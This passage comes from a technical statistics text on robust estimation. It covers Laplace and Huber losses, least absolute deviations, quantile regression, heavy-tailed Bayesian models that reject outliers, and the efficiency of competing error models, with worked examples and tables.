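For any b, the best μ is the one that minimises the sum of absolute distances. As μ increases, it moves closer to every reading above it and further from every reading below it. The slope of the log likelihood is therefore

(number of readings above μ − number below μ)/b,

which is zero when the two numbers are equal. The six readings from the introductory example show the balance.

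| μ | Readings above | Readings below | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.85 | 5 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 9.95 | 4 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 10.05 | 3 | 3 | 5.6 |
| 10.15 | 2 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 12.00 | 1 | 5 | 13.0 |

The sum is 5.6 for every μ from 10.0 to 10.1, so the likelihood has a flat top instead of a single maximum. This can happen whenever the number of readings is even. Here the flat stretch is too short to matter, but if half the readings were near 10 and half near 15, it would cover most of the gap between the two groups.

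In the original units, each reading pulls with a force of sign(y − μ)/b, which gives it a weight proportional to 1/|y − μ|.

The log likelihood is also concave in μ, because each term −|yᵢ − μ| is concave and a sum of concave functions is concave. Unlike the Student-t likelihood with ν = 4 and a fixed σ, it has no second peak near the 15.0. It falls steadily above 10.1, because more readings then pull down than up. An unknown b does not spoil the concavity. With η = 1/b and θ = μ/b, the log likelihood is, apart from a constant,

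n log η − Σ|ηyᵢ − θ|,

which is concave in η and θ together.

### An unprotected scale

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the Laplace scale b is the average absolute distance from the median. For the six readings this is 5.6/6, or 0.93. Without the 15.0, it would be 0.6/5, or 0.12. One bad reading makes the scale nearly eight times as large, and changing the 15.0 to 150 would raise it to 23.4. The Laplace scale can grow without limit because each reading contributes in proportion to its distance from the median, whereas a Student-t scale increases only up to a limit as one reading moves away.

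An inflated b does not change the estimate of μ, since the median is the same for every b, but it does reduce the claimed precision. Under the model, the standard error of the median is about b/√n, which is 0.38 for the six readings and 0.05 for the five good ones. In a Bayesian analysis, b also determines how much weight the data get relative to the prior, so one extreme reading can make the analyst rely too heavily on the prior.

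Even when the errors are Laplace, the average distance from the median is not the best estimate of b in finite samples. David notes that Govindarajulu found better estimates in 1966 using weighted combinations of the sorted observations. Weights chosen for clean Laplace data do not by themselves make the estimate robust. A robust alternative is to use the median absolute deviation, whose expected value under Laplace errors is about b log 2, or 0.69b. For the six readings, the median absolute deviation is 0.15, so the estimate of b is 0.22.

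### Least absolute deviations

In regression with Laplace errors, the maximum likelihood coefficients minimise the sum of absolute residuals. This method, called least absolute deviations, is older than least squares. Roger Boscovich proposed a version for straight lines in 1757, requiring the residuals to average zero, and Laplace later adopted it. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, explains that Francis Edgeworth dropped the zero-average requirement in 1888 and devised an effective way to compute the line. Few people used the method until the 1950s, when researchers recognised it as a linear programme.

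A linear programme minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. The absolute value is not linear, but splitting each residual into a positive part uᵢ and a negative part vᵢ avoids the difficulty. With xᵢ standing for the predictors and β for the coefficients, the problem is to minimise

Σ(uᵢ + vᵢ), subject to yᵢ = xᵢβ + uᵢ − vᵢ, uᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢ ≥ 0.

If uᵢ and vᵢ were both positive, subtracting the same small amount from each would leave the equation true and reduce the sum. So at the minimum one of them must be zero, which makes uᵢ + vᵢ the absolute residual. Adding further linear constraints is easy. Koenker cites a 1959 economic application in which Arrow and Hoffenberg used median regression because they needed positive coefficients.

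Linear programmes have solutions at corners of the region that the constraints allow. In a regression with p coefficients, a corner corresponds to a fit that passes exactly through at least p observations. Consider five observations with x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and responses 0.0, 1.2, 7.0, 3.1 and 4.0. The response of 7.0 is clearly out of line. Least squares gives y = 1.08 + 0.99x, which lies about one unit above each of the other four points. Least absolute deviations gives y = 0.25 + 0.95x, a line through the points at x = 1 and x = 3 that misses those at x = 0 and x = 4 by only 0.25 and 0.05. Replacing 7.0 with 700 would not move it, because the sign of that residual would stay the same. (This protection applies to bad responses; a bad value of x can still drag the line.)

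The likelihood remains concave with any number of coefficients. Unlike a Student-t regression likelihood at small ν, it can grow without limit only if the fit passes exactly through every observation. This is because the likelihood is proportional to b⁻ⁿ exp(−S/b), where S is the sum of absolute residuals, and this tends to zero as b shrinks unless S is zero.

Least squares succeeded in large part because people knew how to compute its estimates. According to an article in the magazine Significance, this was the main reason, and Gauss never gave statistical reasons for preferring least squares to least absolute deviations. The claim about Gauss seems slightly too strong. According to David, Gauss conceded in 1821 that squared error was as arbitrary a criterion as Laplace's absolute error, and considered squared error easier to analyse, but he also thought a small error made twice was preferable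 to one error twice as large.

Least squares has since lost most of its computational advantage over least absolute deviations. Portnoy and Koenker (1997), in *The Gaussian Hare and the Laplacian Tortoise*, combined interior-point methods, which approach the solution through the inside of the allowed region, with a step that first simplifies the data. This made least absolute deviations competitive in speed with least squares at every problem size.

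### Other quantiles

The median splits the data in half, and a small change to the loss produces other splits. For a quantile τ between 0 and 1, a residual u costs

τu if u is positive and (1 − τ)|u| if u is negative.

At τ = 0.9, an observation above the fit has nine times the weight of an equally distant one below it, so the loss is smallest when about nine tenths of the observations lie below the fit. Koenker and Bassett (1978) extended this idea from a single centre to linear regression in *Regression Quantiles*, with least absolute deviations as the case τ = 0.5. They also derived the large-sample distribution of the estimates. Median regression had previously lacked a formal inference method, which Koenker lists as one reason for its slow adoption.

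Quantile regression can describe effects that a single average hides. For example, a treatment might raise the responses of the people who do worst and leave everyone else's unchanged. Its coefficient would then be positive at τ = 0.1 and zero at τ = 0.9. Bassett and Koenker also used regression quantiles to build estimators that are nearly as efficient as least squares under normal errors and much better under many other distributions.

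In 2001 Yu and Moyeed used the same loss in a Bayesian method. They took the density

f(u) = (τ(1 − τ)/b) exp(−loss(u)/b)

as the likelihood. This is the asymmetric Laplace distribution, which falls at different rates on its two sides. Nobody can consistently believe in it as the noise model at several quantiles, since the fit at τ = 0.1 assumes a long upper tail and the fit at τ = 0.9 a long lower one. The likelihood is useful because its maximum is the wanted quantile, but the width of the resulting posterior need not match the real uncertainty.

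An analyst can also use the ordinary Laplace model without believing that errors follow Laplace's law, because fitting it gives the median, which estimates the centre of any symmetric distribution. The best-known theoretical argument for exponential tails does not require that belief either.

### Huber's minimax theorem

Peter Huber published the argument in 1964. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits the paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a model to hold approximately. Huber supposed that errors come from a distribution

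F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution, ε is a known share of contamination and H is any symmetric distribution. The contaminated normal is the special case in which H is a wide Gaussian. Huber did not want to guess H, so he judged an estimator by its largest large-sample variance over all possible H. The best estimator by this criterion is the minimax estimator, the one with the smallest worst case.

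For an M-estimator with score ψ, the variance multiplied by n is

V(ψ, F) = E(ψ²)/(E(ψ′))²,

with both averages taken under F. Huber solved the problem by looking for the F that is hardest to estimate from. The Fisher information of a density f is the average of its squared score,

I(f) = ∫ (f′/f)² f,

and maximum likelihood under that density has variance 1/I(f), again multiplied by n. Huber proved that the minimax estimator is maximum likelihood for the member of the family with the least information, which he called the least favourable distribution. Its density is

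f₀(z) = ((1 − ε)/√(2π)) exp(−ρ(z)),

where

ρ(z) = z²/2 for |z| ≤ k, and ρ(z) = k|z| − k²/2 for |z| > k.

In this formula, k is the distance at which the centre ends and the tails begin, not the width ratio of the contaminated normal. The density is Gaussian inside k and exponential outside it. Since its total probability must be one, k depends on ε through

1/(1 − ε) = 2Φ(k) − 1 + 2φ(k)/k.

At ε = 0.1 this gives k = 1.14. The information of f₀ simplifies to (1 − ε)(2Φ(k) − 1), which is 0.671. The worst-case variance is therefore 1/0.671 = 1.49, and no other estimator that shifts with the data has a smaller one.

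| Estimator | Variance × n, clean normal errors | Largest variance × n, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | unlimited |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.94 |
| Huber's, k = 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.49 |

Huber wrote that he had expected much heavier tails. But an opponent who chooses H to make estimation as hard as possible would gain little from very distant errors, because an estimator can easily limit their effect. Errors at moderate distances do more damage because they resemble ordinary ones. At ε = 0.1, about 63% of the contamination in f₀ lies between 1.14 and 3 units from the centre, and only 4% lies beyond 5.

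The theorem covers variance but not bias, and it assumes symmetric contamination and a known scale for the normal core. Faults that push readings mostly in one direction violate the symmetry assumption. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, later allowed asymmetric contamination and looked for estimates that perform well on a combination of bias and variance.

### Exponential tails and a sharp peak

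Huber's result supports only the tails of the Laplace model. Because f₀ has exponential tails, distant readings exert a constant pull on the estimate, as they do under Laplace errors. An estimator designed for exponential tails has the best guarantee when the contamination is unknown, but real errors need not have such tails, and those in Bailey's data were heavier.

The density f₀ has a rounded, Gaussian centre, where an observation's pull grows in proportion to its distance, so the theorem does not support the Laplace density's sharp peak. Even with half of the data contaminated, the minimax score is linear out to 0.44 units. The median is the limiting case k = 0, which corresponds to ε = 1, when no normal component remains. It gives every residual the same pull, however small, which loses precision under normal errors and makes it only 64% efficient.

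Shevlyakov and Lee (2002), in *Robust Lp-Norm Estimators of Multivariate Location in Models with a Bounded Variance*, studied a family of distributions that includes both the Gaussian and the Laplace. The least informative member is the Gaussian under a bound on the variance, but a bound on the density at the centre leads instead to the Laplace, with its central peak.

If all we know about one-dimensional errors is that their density at the centre is at least c, the median's variance, 1/(4f(0)²), is at most 1/(4c²). Maximum likelihood cannot have a larger variance than the median, so every density in this family has information of at least 4c². A Laplace density of height c at the centre has exactly that much, so it is the hardest case and the median is the minimax estimator. This is a good argument for someone who knows almost nothing about the errors beyond how often they are close to zero.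 Someone who also knows that most errors are roughly normal can do better with Huber's estimator.

#### Peirce's reaction times

Real errors can be more sharply peaked than the normal distribution. The American scientist Charles Peirce recorded about 500 reaction times to a sharp sound on each of 24 days, and concluded that they broadly followed the normal law. Wilson and Hilferty (1929), in *Note on C. S. Peirce's Experimental Discussion of the Law of Errors*, disagreed. Each day, between 4% and 94% more readings lay within a quarter of a standard deviation of the mean than the normal law predicts. An average of 5.6 readings a day lay more than 3.1 standard deviations from the mean, where the normal law predicts one. The median was more precisely determined than the mean on 13 days and less precisely on nine. Koenker (2009), in *The median is the message*, reanalysed the data and also found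 normality implausible and the median an attractive alternative to the mean.

Wilson and Hilferty mention that a student of the mathematician Maurice Fréchet fitted the normal and Laplace laws to several of Peirce's curves and that Laplace's fitted better, but the comparison did not include a Student-t. The Laplace distribution predicts 6.2 readings beyond 3.1 standard deviations, close to the observed average, and a Student-t with ν = 4 predicts 5.9. Near the centre, the Laplace predicts an excess of 51% over the normal and the t predicts 31%. The observed median over the 24 days is about 28%, and only six days exceed 51%.

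The most extreme readings also fit the t better than the Laplace. On some days, the largest error was more than 15 standard deviations. In 12,000 readings, the Laplace distribution predicts about 0.000007 errors that large, and the t predicts about 0.4. Neither model is quite right, because the readings on most days were skewed towards long reaction times and the average drifted from day to day. Still, Peirce's data are stronger evidence against normal errors than for Laplace errors in particular.

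### The Huber loss

The function ρ in Huber's theorem, now known as the Huber loss, combines the squared loss of the normal with the absolute loss of the Laplace. Its score is ψ(z) = z when |z| ≤ k and ±k otherwise, with the sign of z. The estimate approaches the mean as k grows and the median as k shrinks.

For the six readings, take σ = 0.222 from the rescaled median absolute deviation and k = 1.14. The cap on a reading's pull then lies at a distance of 0.25. The five lower readings stay within it, and the 15.0 pulls as if it were only 0.25 above the estimate. The balance is

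(50 − 5μ) + 0.25 = 0,

which gives μ = 10.05. The estimate would be the same if the last reading were 150, and the flat stretch between 10.0 and 10.1 has disappeared because small residuals once again count in proportion to their size.

Because f₀ is a proper density, the Huber loss also corresponds to a noise model, with a normal core and exponential tails. The loss is convex, so for a fixed σ any local minimum is also a global minimum, in regression as well as for a single centre. But it is less simple to use than the Laplace model, because the analyst has to choose k and estimate σ robustly to set where the cap begins, whereas the median requires neither.

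## What should happen to an observation far from the rest

Under Laplace errors or the Huber loss, a reading a hundred units away has the same pull on the estimate as one ten units away. Under Student-t errors, the pull fades with distance, while under a contaminated normal it drops and then climbs again. The three models differ most sharply here, and the difference matters most when the data contain gross errors. The table gives the pull at six distances, with b = 1 for the Laplace, ν = 4 for the Student-t, and ε = 0.1 and k = 3 for the contaminated normal.

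| Distance z | Normal | Laplace | Student-t | Contaminated normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.48 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 30 | 1 | 0.17 | 3.33 |

With these settings, the standard deviation is 1.41 for Laplace and Student-t errors and 1.34 for the mixture, so the last three columns are roughly comparable. The pull is smallest under the Laplace model at a distance of two units, under the mixture at five, and under the Student-t beyond about 6.4. Different models therefore protect best against mild faults and against large errors such as misplaced decimal points.

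### One outlier against everything else

Most of the theory concerns the bottom of the table, where an outlier moves off to infinity. Bayesian statisticians call this subject conflict resolution, because one source of information contradicts the others. In *Robustness to outliers in location-scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions*, Desgagné (2015) credits Bruno de Finetti with first describing it in 1961. Dawid (1973) and O'Hagan (1979) developed the formal theory for a location parameter.

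Suppose that the scale is known, and that the other readings and any prior information together give μ a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². After one more reading y, the posterior density of μ is proportional to

exp(−(μ − m)²/(2s²)) × f((y − μ)/σ).

This density falls to zero at both ends, so its derivative integrates to zero. Working out the derivative gives

posterior mean of μ = m + (s²/σ) × E[ψ((y − μ)/σ)],

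where E is the average over the posterior. The outlier therefore moves the posterior mean by its average pull times s²/σ, and each column of the table translates directly into a shift.

Under Laplace errors (with b in place of σ) the pull is 1 however far away y is, so the shift settles at s²/b. The posterior keeps its normal shape and its variance. Under Student-t errors the pull goes to zero, and the posterior returns to what it would have been without the outlier. Under the contaminated normal, a very distant reading almost certainly comes from the wide component, whose variance is k²σ². The shift is then

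(y − m) × s²/(s² + k²σ²),

which grows without limit, though more slowly than under normal errors, where k² is replaced by 1.

For example, let m = 10.0 and s = 0.1, and let σ and b both be 0.2.

| Error model | Shift when y = 15 | Shift when y = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 28.0 |
| Contaminated normal, k = 3 | 0.14 | 3.8 |
| Laplace | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

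A shift of 0.05 is half a posterior standard deviation, which is tolerable for one bad reading, but the shifts add up when several outliers lie on the same side. Desgagné illustrates this with the sample 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, x, x, x, x. As x goes to infinity, the median stays at 50, the largest good reading, although the centre of the good readings is 30. The median has not broken down, since it remains among the good readings, but few people would choose 50 to summarise them.

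The Student-t result depends on the rest of the information having lighter tails than the t distribution. When sources of information conflict, the posterior generally follows the one with the lightest tails, even if that source is wrong. Suppose an analyst combines t errors of known scale with a badly mistaken normal prior for μ. The likelihood has power-law tails in μ however many readings there are, so if the prior is centred far enough from the readings, the posterior stays near the prior.

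### When the scale is unknown

Analysts rarely know the scale σ, and when they estimate it along with μ, an outlier can affect the posterior through σ even after its pull on μ has vanished. Under Laplace errors, the estimated scale grows in proportion to the outlier's distance, as does σ in a contaminated normal with fixed k. Under Student-t errors, the estimated scale still grows, but only up to a limit.

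The reason lies in the outlier's term in the likelihood, f((y − μ)/σ)/σ. Far out, the t density is proportional to |z|^(−(ν+1)). Substituting (y − μ)/σ for z produces a factor of σ^(ν+1), and dividing by σ removes one power. As y goes to infinity,

(1/σ) f((y − μ)/σ) / f(y) → σ^ν.

Since f(y) contains no unknown parameters, it cancels when one normalises the posterior, and only σ^ν remains.

Gagnon and Hayashi (2023), in *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression*, proved that as outliers move away from the rest of the data, the whole posterior converges to a distribution in which σ^ν replaces each outlier's density term and everything else is the same. They call this partial rejection because each outlier still contributes a factor of σ^ν. This factor does not involve the regression coefficients directly, but it favours large values of σ, which make every coefficient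 more uncertain.

To measure the effect, they simulated 20 observations at x = 1, 2, …, 20 with an intercept and slope of 1 and standard normal errors. They then raised the last observation further and further. The table compares the limiting posterior for the slope with the posterior from the other 19 observations alone, which is what completely rejecting the last observation would give.

| ν | Mean, outlier at infinity | Mean, outlier removed | Standard deviation, outlier at infinity | Standard deviation, outlier removed |
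|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.039 | 1.039 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 1.030 | 1.034 | 0.045 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 1.022 | 1.027 | 0.072 | 0.040 |

The outlier hardly changes the estimated slope, but it raises the standard deviation by 18% at ν = 4 and by 80% at ν = 10. Each of the 19 good observations contributes a factor of 1/σ to the likelihood, which lowers it when σ is large. At ν = 10, the outlier cancels ten of these factors. Gagnon and Hayashi recommend ν of about 4, which is nearly as robust as ν = 1 and increases the variance by only about 10% when the errors are normal.

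### How many outliers a Student-t model can withstand

The same trace limits the number of outliers. In a maximum likelihood fit with t errors, the sum of wᵢzᵢ² over all n readings equals n, and the contribution of a very distant reading approaches ν + 1. If r readings are far away, the good readings must therefore make up the remaining

n − r(ν + 1).

In the fit to the six introductory readings with ν = 4, the reading of 15.0 accounted for about five of the six units. That left only about one for the other five readings, so the estimated σ was about twice their standard deviation.

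If r(ν + 1) is greater than n, the outliers' terms alone exceed n at any fixed σ once they are far enough away, so σ has to grow with them. Suppose five of seven readings stay close together while the other two move away as a pair. With ν = 4, the estimate of μ lies a seventh of the way from the five to the pair, however far away the pair is, compared with two sevenths for the mean.

The breakdown point is therefore about 1/(ν + 1), which is 50% for ν = 1, 20% for ν = 4 and 9% for ν = 10. Gagnon and Hayashi's conditions for the Bayesian regression lead to the same figure when there are many more observations than coefficients. A large ν limits the influence of any single gross error, but it is a poor choice for data with many of them.

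Their theorem proves only that a smaller share of outliers is safe. To check whether a larger share does harm, Gagnon (2025) repeated the 20-observation experiment with more outliers in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*. When two observations (10% of the data) were raised together, the model with ν = 10 was on the borderline, and its estimate no longer settled down as it had with a single outlier. When three were raised, its estimated slope rose much like the normal model's.

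### Tails that leave no trace

An outlier would leave no trace at all if the power of σ were zero. A density with tails proportional to |z|^(−(1+α)) leaves σ^α, so α would have to be zero and the tails proportional to 1/|z|. Such a density cannot integrate to one, because the area under 1/|z| is infinite. Dividing by a power of the logarithm makes the area finite:

f(z) ∝ 1/(|z| (log |z|)^λ) for large |z|, with λ > 1.

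The ratio of the outlier's term to f(y) is then

(|y|/|y − μ|) × (log |y| / log(|y − μ|/σ))^λ.

Both factors tend to 1 as y goes to infinity, because shifting and scaling a huge number by a fixed μ and σ makes a negligible difference to its logarithm. The outlier's term becomes a constant, and the posterior converges to the one without the outlier, which is called whole rejection. Desgagné calls densities with such tails log-regularly varying and proves that they give whole rejection for location and scale together. The good readings need only outnumber the outliers on each side separately, so six are enough against five outliers on the left and five on the right.

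His main example is the log-Pareto-tailed normal. The user chooses the share of probability in the centre, where the density is exactly standard normal. With a share of 95%, the log-Pareto tails start at 1.96 and λ is 4.08. The pull follows from differentiating the logarithm of the tail:

ψ(z) = 1/z + λ/(z log z) for z > 1.96.

Under this model, a reading's influence jumps from 1.96 to 3.60 where the tail begins, because the density at first falls more steeply there than the normal. The influence then declines to 1.57 at three units from the centre, 0.71 at five, 0.28 at ten and 0.07 at thirty. A reading just outside the centre therefore has more influence than it would under the normal. In the tail, influence drops below that under a t with ν = 4 only beyond about four units.

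Desgagné compared three models on the 21 whole numbers from −10 to 10 plus one reading that he moved from 0 to 100. The table shows the maximum likelihood estimates with that reading at 100, and the limit of the scale estimate as the reading moves further away.

| Error model | μ, reading at 100 | σ, reading at 100 | σ, reading at infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.55 | 21.65 | unlimited |
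| Student-t, ν = 10 | 0.35 | 8.44 | 8.71 |
| Log-Pareto-tailed normal | 0.05 | 6.28 | 6.06 |

Without the moving reading, σ would be about 6.06 in all three models. Under the log-Pareto tails, the reading had the most influence at about 16, where μ was roughly 0.8 and σ roughly 7. Its influence faded beyond that point.

Log-Pareto tails improve on the t model mainly in estimating the scale. In 25,000 simulated samples of 30 readings, where on average 10% of the readings came from a normal with six times the standard deviation, the mean squared error for μ was 0.05 with log-Pareto tails, 0.06 with the t and 0.15 with the normal. For σ it was 0.11, 0.32 and 1.46. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the t family, because ν was 10 and outliers affect the estimates less when ν is smaller. Still, someone who needs only the location has little reason to prefer log-Pareto tails to a t with small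 ν. The scale matters more for calculating intervals or using standardised residuals to identify outliers.

These tails are hard to believe as a literal description of errors. With the settings above, about one error in 220,000 would exceed a million scale units, whereas for a t with ν = 4 the probability is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴. No moment of the error exists, not even the mean absolute error. The posterior for μ and σ still usually has finite moments, but the prediction for a new observation has no mean, so users have to report its median.

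### Whole rejection in regression

Gagnon, Desgagné and Bédard (2016) extended the result to regression in *A New Bayesian Approach to Robustness Against Outliers in Linear Regression*. With n observations and p coefficients, whole rejection holds for up to n/2 − (p − 1/2) outliers, and this limit as a share of the observations approaches one half as n grows. They call log-regularly varying tails "almost" necessary because tails like z⁻² are too light and 1/|z| is not a proper density.

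Mixtures can also reject an outlier completely. In a contaminated normal with one distant reading y, the likelihood is highest when the scale multiplier k equals |y − μ|/σ. With this k, the reading's density is proportional to 1/|y − μ| and does not depend on σ. This tail need not integrate to one, because the analyst chose k after seeing the outlier.

Hamura, Irie and Sugasawa (2020), in *Log-Regularly Varying Scale Mixture of Normals for Robust Regression*, obtain the same protection from a proper model. They keep the narrow normal component, but give each outlying error its own variance u, drawn from the density

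γ / ((1 + u)(1 + log(1 + u))^(1+γ)).

The errors have log-regularly varying tails because u does. Whole rejection holds if there are at least as many good observations as outliers and predictors combined. With an added parameter that makes the tails lighter, only the setting with the heaviest tails gave whole rejection. A Gibbs sampler can fit the mixture because each error is normal given its variance, whereas the log-Pareto-tailed normal requires more general sampling methods.

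#### Gagnon's shorter proof

The difficult step in proving all these theorems is exchanging a limit and an integral. Each outlier's density term converges for fixed parameter values, but the posterior's normalising constant is an integral over all parameter values. For some of those values the regression passes close to the outlier, however far away it is, and the convergence argument fails there.

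Gagnon's 2025 proof splits the possible coefficients into two regions, using ω to measure the distance of the outliers. In the first, every fitted value is at most ω/2 in absolute value, so the outliers are still far from the fit. Their density terms, divided by their limits, therefore stay below a bound that does not depend on ω, which justifies exchanging the limit and the integral. In the second, some fitted value exceeds ω/2 in absolute value, which requires very large coefficients. The prior probability of such coefficients falls exponentially, fast enough to outweigh the heavy tails of the errors, so this region's contribution tends to zero as ω grows.

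The proof covers both partial and whole rejection under three assumptions. First, the error density is positive, bounded, symmetric and decreasing away from zero, and its tails either follow a power law or are log-regularly varying. Second, the prior for the coefficients given σ is normal and the prior for σ² is inverse gamma, although Gagnon shows that other priors with exponentially falling tails for the coefficients also work. Third, the share of outliers is below 1/(α + 1) for power-law tails, where α = ν for the t, or at most one half for log-regularly varying tails.

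Earlier proofs were long and technical because they allowed priors with much heavier tails and so could not use this shortcut. The restriction to light-tailed priors also matters in practice, because such a prior can itself conflict with the data, though Gagnon assumes that it does not.

#### Outliers in a single measurement

*Outlier-Robust Bayesian Multivariate Analysis with Correlation-Intact Sandwich Mixture* (Hamura, Irie and Sugasawa, 2025) first extended the proofs to observations made up of several correlated measurements. Often only one of the measurements is bad, but a multivariate t reduces the weight of the whole observation and so loses information from the good ones. The 2025 model instead multiplies each measurement's error by its own random factor, which is 1 for an ordinary measurement and comes from a log-Pareto distribution for an outlying one. As the bad measurements go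 to infinity, the posterior for the coefficients and the covariance matrix converges to the one based on all the good measurements, including those from partly bad observations.

Whole rejection requires the factors to take negative as well as positive values. If two errors are positively correlated and the first measurement is extremely high, a factor that must be positive implies that the first underlying error was positive too. The second error was then probably also positive, so the bad measurement still influences the analysis of the good one. If the factor is equally likely to be negative, the sign of the underlying error is unknown and this influence disappears. Student-t tails do not give whole rejection here either.

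O'Hagan and Pericchi warned in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* that the available proofs did not begin to address models as complex as those in routine use. The newer results narrow that gap but still cover only particular classes of model.

### Outliers that are not far enough away

Whole rejection is a statement about a limit, and real outliers are at a finite distance. Gagnon and Desgagné (2024), in *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers*, show how much this can matter. They compare log-Pareto tails with Tukey's biweight, an M-estimator with the pull

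ψ(z) = z(1 − (z/4.685)²)² for |z| up to 4.685, and zero beyond.

A reading five units away has no influence on the biweight estimate. Like Hampel's estimator, the biweight does not correspond to any proper density. Under a proper model, an outlier's weight can approach zero but never reach it.

Gagnon and Desgagné use an experiment that measured how long rats took to get through a shuttlebox after different numbers of electric shocks. Several observations are out of line, though none is extremely far away. The normal model gives a slope of −0.61, with a 95% interval from −0.85 to −0.38. A Bayesian version of the biweight, which replaces the log likelihood with the biweight loss, gives −0.41, with an interval from −0.49 to −0.34. Gagnon and Desgagné also fitted a log-Pareto model, and the outliers still noticeably influenced its line at every λ above 1 that they tried. The line became insensitive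 to the outliers only when λ was exactly 1, where the density is improper.

Although t models with ν around 1 reject outliers only partially, they agreed with the biweight on these data. Gagnon and Desgagné attribute this to the flatter shape of the t density, and the pulls are consistent with that explanation. For the log-Pareto model they used, with 90% of the probability in the centre, the pull at three units is 1.15, against 0.6 for the Cauchy distribution. At equal σ, the Cauchy pull is smaller out to about 15 units. Tails that are better in the limit can therefore be worse at the distances where the outliers actually lie. Gagnon and Desgagné expect the methods to differ this much only when contamination is severe. On a second data set with more predictors, the log-Pareto model resisted outliers better than the t models.

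### The case against rejection

This theory assumes that the distant readings are the bad ones, which is not obvious in the rat experiment. Most of the observations that the biweight downweights come from rats that received few shocks, and they suggest a relationship that falls steeply at first and then levels off. If the true relationship is curved, these are the most informative points in the data set, and the biweight's narrow interval describes the slope of a line that fits only part of the range. Gagnon and Desgagné suggest that the robust fit might lead an analyst to try a curved model with unequal error variances.

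Sivia argues in *Dealing with Duff Data* that the classical problem of outliers does not really exist for a Bayesian, because detecting an outlier means that the model is inadequate. A heavy-tailed error distribution is one way to improve the model. Others are adding a missing predictor or fitting a curve instead of a line. The error distribution is the easiest part to change, but changing it can make the misfit less visible without explaining it.

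Gagnon and colleagues' simulated house-price data contain both erroneous and genuine outliers. Of the 50 houses, one represents a damaged house, one a data entry error that recorded a value of $20,000, and one an eco-friendly house worth $1,000,000. The true σ is 40 (in thousands of dollars), which the normal model estimates as 96.5 and the log-Pareto model as 47.9. But the log-Pareto model downweights the eco-friendly house along with the data entry error. That is reasonable for valuing ordinary houses, but not for estimating what eco-friendly features are worth, since the eco-friendly house is the only relevant observation.

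The same example partly answers the objection. Under the normal model, the eco-friendly house lies only 2.5 scale units from its fitted value, because the outliers have inflated σ and pulled the fit towards them. Under the log-Pareto model, it lies 6.3 units away. An analyst is therefore more likely to notice the house and ask what is unusual about it after fitting the log-Pareto model, even though that model gives it little weight. This only helps if someone examines the residuals, which is less likely when the fit is one of thousands in an automated analysis.

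Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, argued that rules for rejecting readings are insurance policies rather than significance tests. On this view, the analyst weighs the precision a rule loses when the data are clean against the error it prevents when they are not, and does not have to prove that a reading is bad before limiting its influence. The argument is a good defence of robust estimates when the analyst has already settled on the quantity to estimate. It does not help with the rat experiment, where the doubt is whether a straight line was the right thing to estimate.

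#### Two groups that disagree

Rejecting distant readings is hardest to justify when they agree with each other. Suppose five readings lie close to 10 and four close to 15, with a known scale of σ = 0.2. Under normal errors, the posterior has a single narrow peak at 12.2, where there are no readings. Under t errors with ν = 4, the posterior has one peak near 10 and another near 15, and the peak near 10 is about 300,000 times as high.

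Two peaks describe the disagreement better than a single peak between the groups, but odds of 300,000 to one are far too extreme for a majority of one reading. With five readings in each group the peaks would be equally high, and one more reading near 15 would reverse the odds. The calculation treats the readings as independent, so it counts each one in the smaller group as a separate, very improbable error. Four readings that agree are more likely to share a cause, such as a miscalibrated instrument or a real change in the quantity, and no model with independent errors allows for that.

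The answer also depends heavily on whether the scale is known. With σ fixed at 0.2, the t model with ν = 4 practically ignores the smaller group. If σ is estimated, maximum likelihood raises it to about 2.5 to cover both groups, because four outliers among nine readings are far more than the 20% that the model can withstand. The two peaks then merge into one near 12.0, close to the mean.

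## How much precision each model costs and gains

When errors are normal, no estimate is more precise than the mean, so the three replacements are all somewhat less precise. When the tails are heavier, the mean is no longer the best estimate, and the replacements usually improve on it. Efficiency measures both the loss and the gain. An estimate that is 80% efficient needs 125 readings to match the precision that the best possible estimate gets from 100.

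The table gives large-sample efficiencies in per cent, with the true error distribution in the rows and the fitted model in the columns. The fitted Student-t has ν = 4 and the fitted contaminated normal has ε = 0.1 and k = 3, with σ estimated in both. The contaminated normal in the last row has the same ε and k.

| True errors | Normal (mean) | Student-t | Contaminated normal | Laplace (median) |
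|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 89 | 95† | 64 |
| Student-t, ν = 9 | 93 | 97† | 98† | 72 |
| Student-t, ν = 5 | 80 | 100† | 97† | 77 |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 50 | 99† | 92† | 81 |
| Cauchy | 0 | 64† | 0† | 81 |
| Laplace | 50 | 76† | 65† | 100 |
| Contaminated normal | 70 | 96† | 100 | 70† |

The entries marked † are calculations from the formulas below, not published figures. (The Student-t fit at ν = 5 is 99.7% efficient, which rounds to 100.)

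Compared with the mean, the t model loses little precision when the errors are normal and gains a lot when they are heavy-tailed. With normal errors, the t fit needs 112 readings to do as well as the mean of 100, and the median needs 157. With t errors at ν = 3, the t fit needs 101 readings to match the best estimate from 100, the median needs 123 and the mean needs 200. The median is least precise relative to the best estimate when the errors are close to normal.

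### Efficiency as a correlation

Efficiency depends on how closely the fitted model's score follows the true one. Let ψ(e) be the fitted score at an error e, and g(e) the score of the distribution that the errors really follow. In the variance formula from Huber's theorem, E[ψ²]/(E[ψ′])², integration by parts turns E[ψ′] into E[ψg]. Dividing the smallest possible variance, 1/E[g²], by the result gives

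efficiency = (E[ψg])² / (E[ψ²] × E[g²]).

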